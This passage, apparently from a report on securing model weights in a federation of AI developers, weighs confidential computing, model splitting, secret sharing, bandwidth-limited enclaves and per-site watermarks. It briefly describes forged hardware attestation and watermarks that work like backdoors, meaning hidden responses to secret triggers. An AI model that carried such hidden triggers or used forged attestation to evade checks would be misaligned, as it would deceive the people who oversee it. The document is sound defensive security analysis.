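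Protection can make training on several GPUs far slower, because they exchange gradients at every step. Researchers at the University of Southern California reported in 2025 that a training step on four protected GPUs took about eight times as long on average as without protection, and over 40 times as long for the worst-affected model. Each GPU had to encrypt and authenticate what it sent, then check and decrypt what it received. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links between GPUs in hardware, and Nvidia claims nearly the same throughput as without encryption. A federation should test this on its own training program before relying on Nvidia's claim.

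If encryption limits a link to 4 GB per second, exchanging the 14 GB of gradients from a 7-billion-parameter model takes 3.5 seconds. That delay is negligible between sites that exchange gradients once every 40 minutes, but GPUs within a site that do so at every one-second step would spend most of their time waiting. Loading a 140 GB model at the same speed would take 35 seconds, which matters mainly to a service that often starts models from cold or moves KV caches out of GPU memory.

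### When the operator is the attacker

In 2025, several academic teams with physical access to servers broke leading trusted execution environments from Intel and AMD. They could obtain secrets that the hardware was supposed to hide and, in some cases, forge attestation evidence. Because Nvidia's protection relies partly on the main processor, forged evidence could also make an unprotected GPU system look protected to a remote key server.

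Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and Intel advised customers to keep their servers physically secure. Thiergart and colleagues also note that manufacturers' commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

That answer is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the provider's guards but worries about other customers or a curious administrator. It is much weaker for a federation of competitors, where a member the weights' owner doesn't trust may own the building, employ the guards and have months alone with the machine. The other members would see valid attestation the whole time.

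Confidential computing is still worth using against stolen passwords, malicious software and administrators who have only remote access, but it should not be the only thing stopping a member from taking the model. Members could put the machines in a neutral data centre, although each would then have to send its private data there. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that detect tampering wherever data are unencrypted and perhaps erase their secrets in response. They warn that such features take years to develop, so buyers must press chip makers for them early.

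### Keeping the whole model away from each site

Exchanging only adapters still leaves the base model at every site, so the combined model stays private only if the base is public or the host keeps the finished adapters to itself. Expert modules are well suited to keeping the full set of parts at the host. In FlexOlmo, each owner needs only the public anchor and its own expert, so no other party has to hold every expert. A thief who breaks into one owner's site gets only one private expert. The host becomes the most attractive target, but defending one site to a high standard is easier than defending five.

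The members can also split the model by layer, as Pluralis-8B does with its seven stages. If each stage were held at one site with an independent 2% annual risk of theft, the chance of losing all seven in a year would be about one in a trillion. But open networks need many copies of each stage. With 330 participants spread evenly, each stage has about 47 holders, and the chance that thieves could collect all seven stages in a year rises to about 3%. If all 330 held the whole model, at least one theft would be almost certain.

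Even 3% is too optimistic if one attacker can join under several names and ask for a different stage each time. Someone with six of the seven stages might also train a replacement for the missing one at much lower cost than training the whole model. An institutional federation can check identities to stop attackers from joining under several names, but its members would have to communicate at every training step.

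A cryptographic method splits each weight between sites, instead of splitting the model by layer. One site could hold 5.2 and another −4.5, which add up to the true weight of 0.7. If the first number is random, neither share reveals the weight. The sites can then compute together without combining their shares, a technique called secure multi-party computation. Li and colleagues describe it as stronger cryptographic protection that often needs more computation. It is better suited to adding up updates than to training a large model.

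### Isolation and the bandwidth problem

Physical isolation keeps full weights at a site but makes them hard to reach and carry away. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, systems that use the weights sit in a "weight enclave", a closed network inside one building that runs only signed code. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, so even an undetected intruder would need a very long time to copy the model.

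For a trillion-parameter model of 2 TB, a limit of 63 KB per second would make the copy take a year. The same limit would apply to honest federated updates:

| What a site sends | Size | Time at 63 KB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 TB | One year |
| An update with the compression used for Covenant-72B | 27 GB | Five days |
| A small adapter | 6 GB | 26 hours |

Limiting outbound data protects the weights only if the outputs that must leave a site are much smaller than the model. A federation that exchanges full weights violates this assumption, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. They would require encrypted physical media for larger transfers and say that training across distant sites may be infeasible. Their one speculative example is reinforcement learning in which couriers carry gradients between sites once a day.

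The draft allows encrypted links between buildings outside the enclaves, with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. It lists as an open question whether such links can keep out the most capable states. The draft also requires every facility to meet every SL5 requirement, so a partner that could reach only SL3 could not join.

| Approach | What a thief gets from one member | Main cost |
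|---|---|---|
| Full weights at every site | The whole model | Every site needs strong security |
| Confidential computing | Encrypted files, unless the protection fails | Suitable chips, possible slowdown on several GPUs |
| Experts combined by one host | The public anchor and one expert | The host must be trusted and well defended |
| Layers split among members | One stage | Constant communication during training |
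| Physical isolation | The whole model, if the thief can get it out | Very slow exchange of updates |

Having one host combine separately trained expert modules looks best for institutions that have distinct specialities and all trust the host. If every member must hold the whole model, the federation should admit only sites that meet a common security standard, and use confidential computing as an extra layer of protection.

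### Tracing a leaked copy

A federation can also try to identify the source of a leak through per-site watermarking, which gives each site a slightly different version of the model that responds unusually to secret test inputs. If a stolen copy appears online, an investigator can send it these inputs to see which site's version it is. This is called a black-box watermark because the investigator can check it without access to the stolen weights.

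Kotevska and colleagues describe a demonstration of one such method, TraMark, in which tracing was near-perfect and the model lost no material accuracy. The demonstration used ten clients and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and took about 45 minutes on one GPU. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how well tracing would work on a language model that a thief might fine-tune, compress or merge with another.

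Colluding members could also compare or average their copies of the weights to weaken the watermarks. A watermark of this kind is a hidden response to a secret trigger, which is how a backdoor works, so a site's own defences might flag it. Whoever inserts the watermarks could, in principle, leak one member's copy and falsely blame that member, so the federation would need a neutral record of who received which version.

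Even a perfect trace identifies the site whose copy leaked but not the person who took it, so a hospital that was hacked would look the same as one that sold the model. Tracing may discourage members from selling their copies, but it cannot recover leaked weights.
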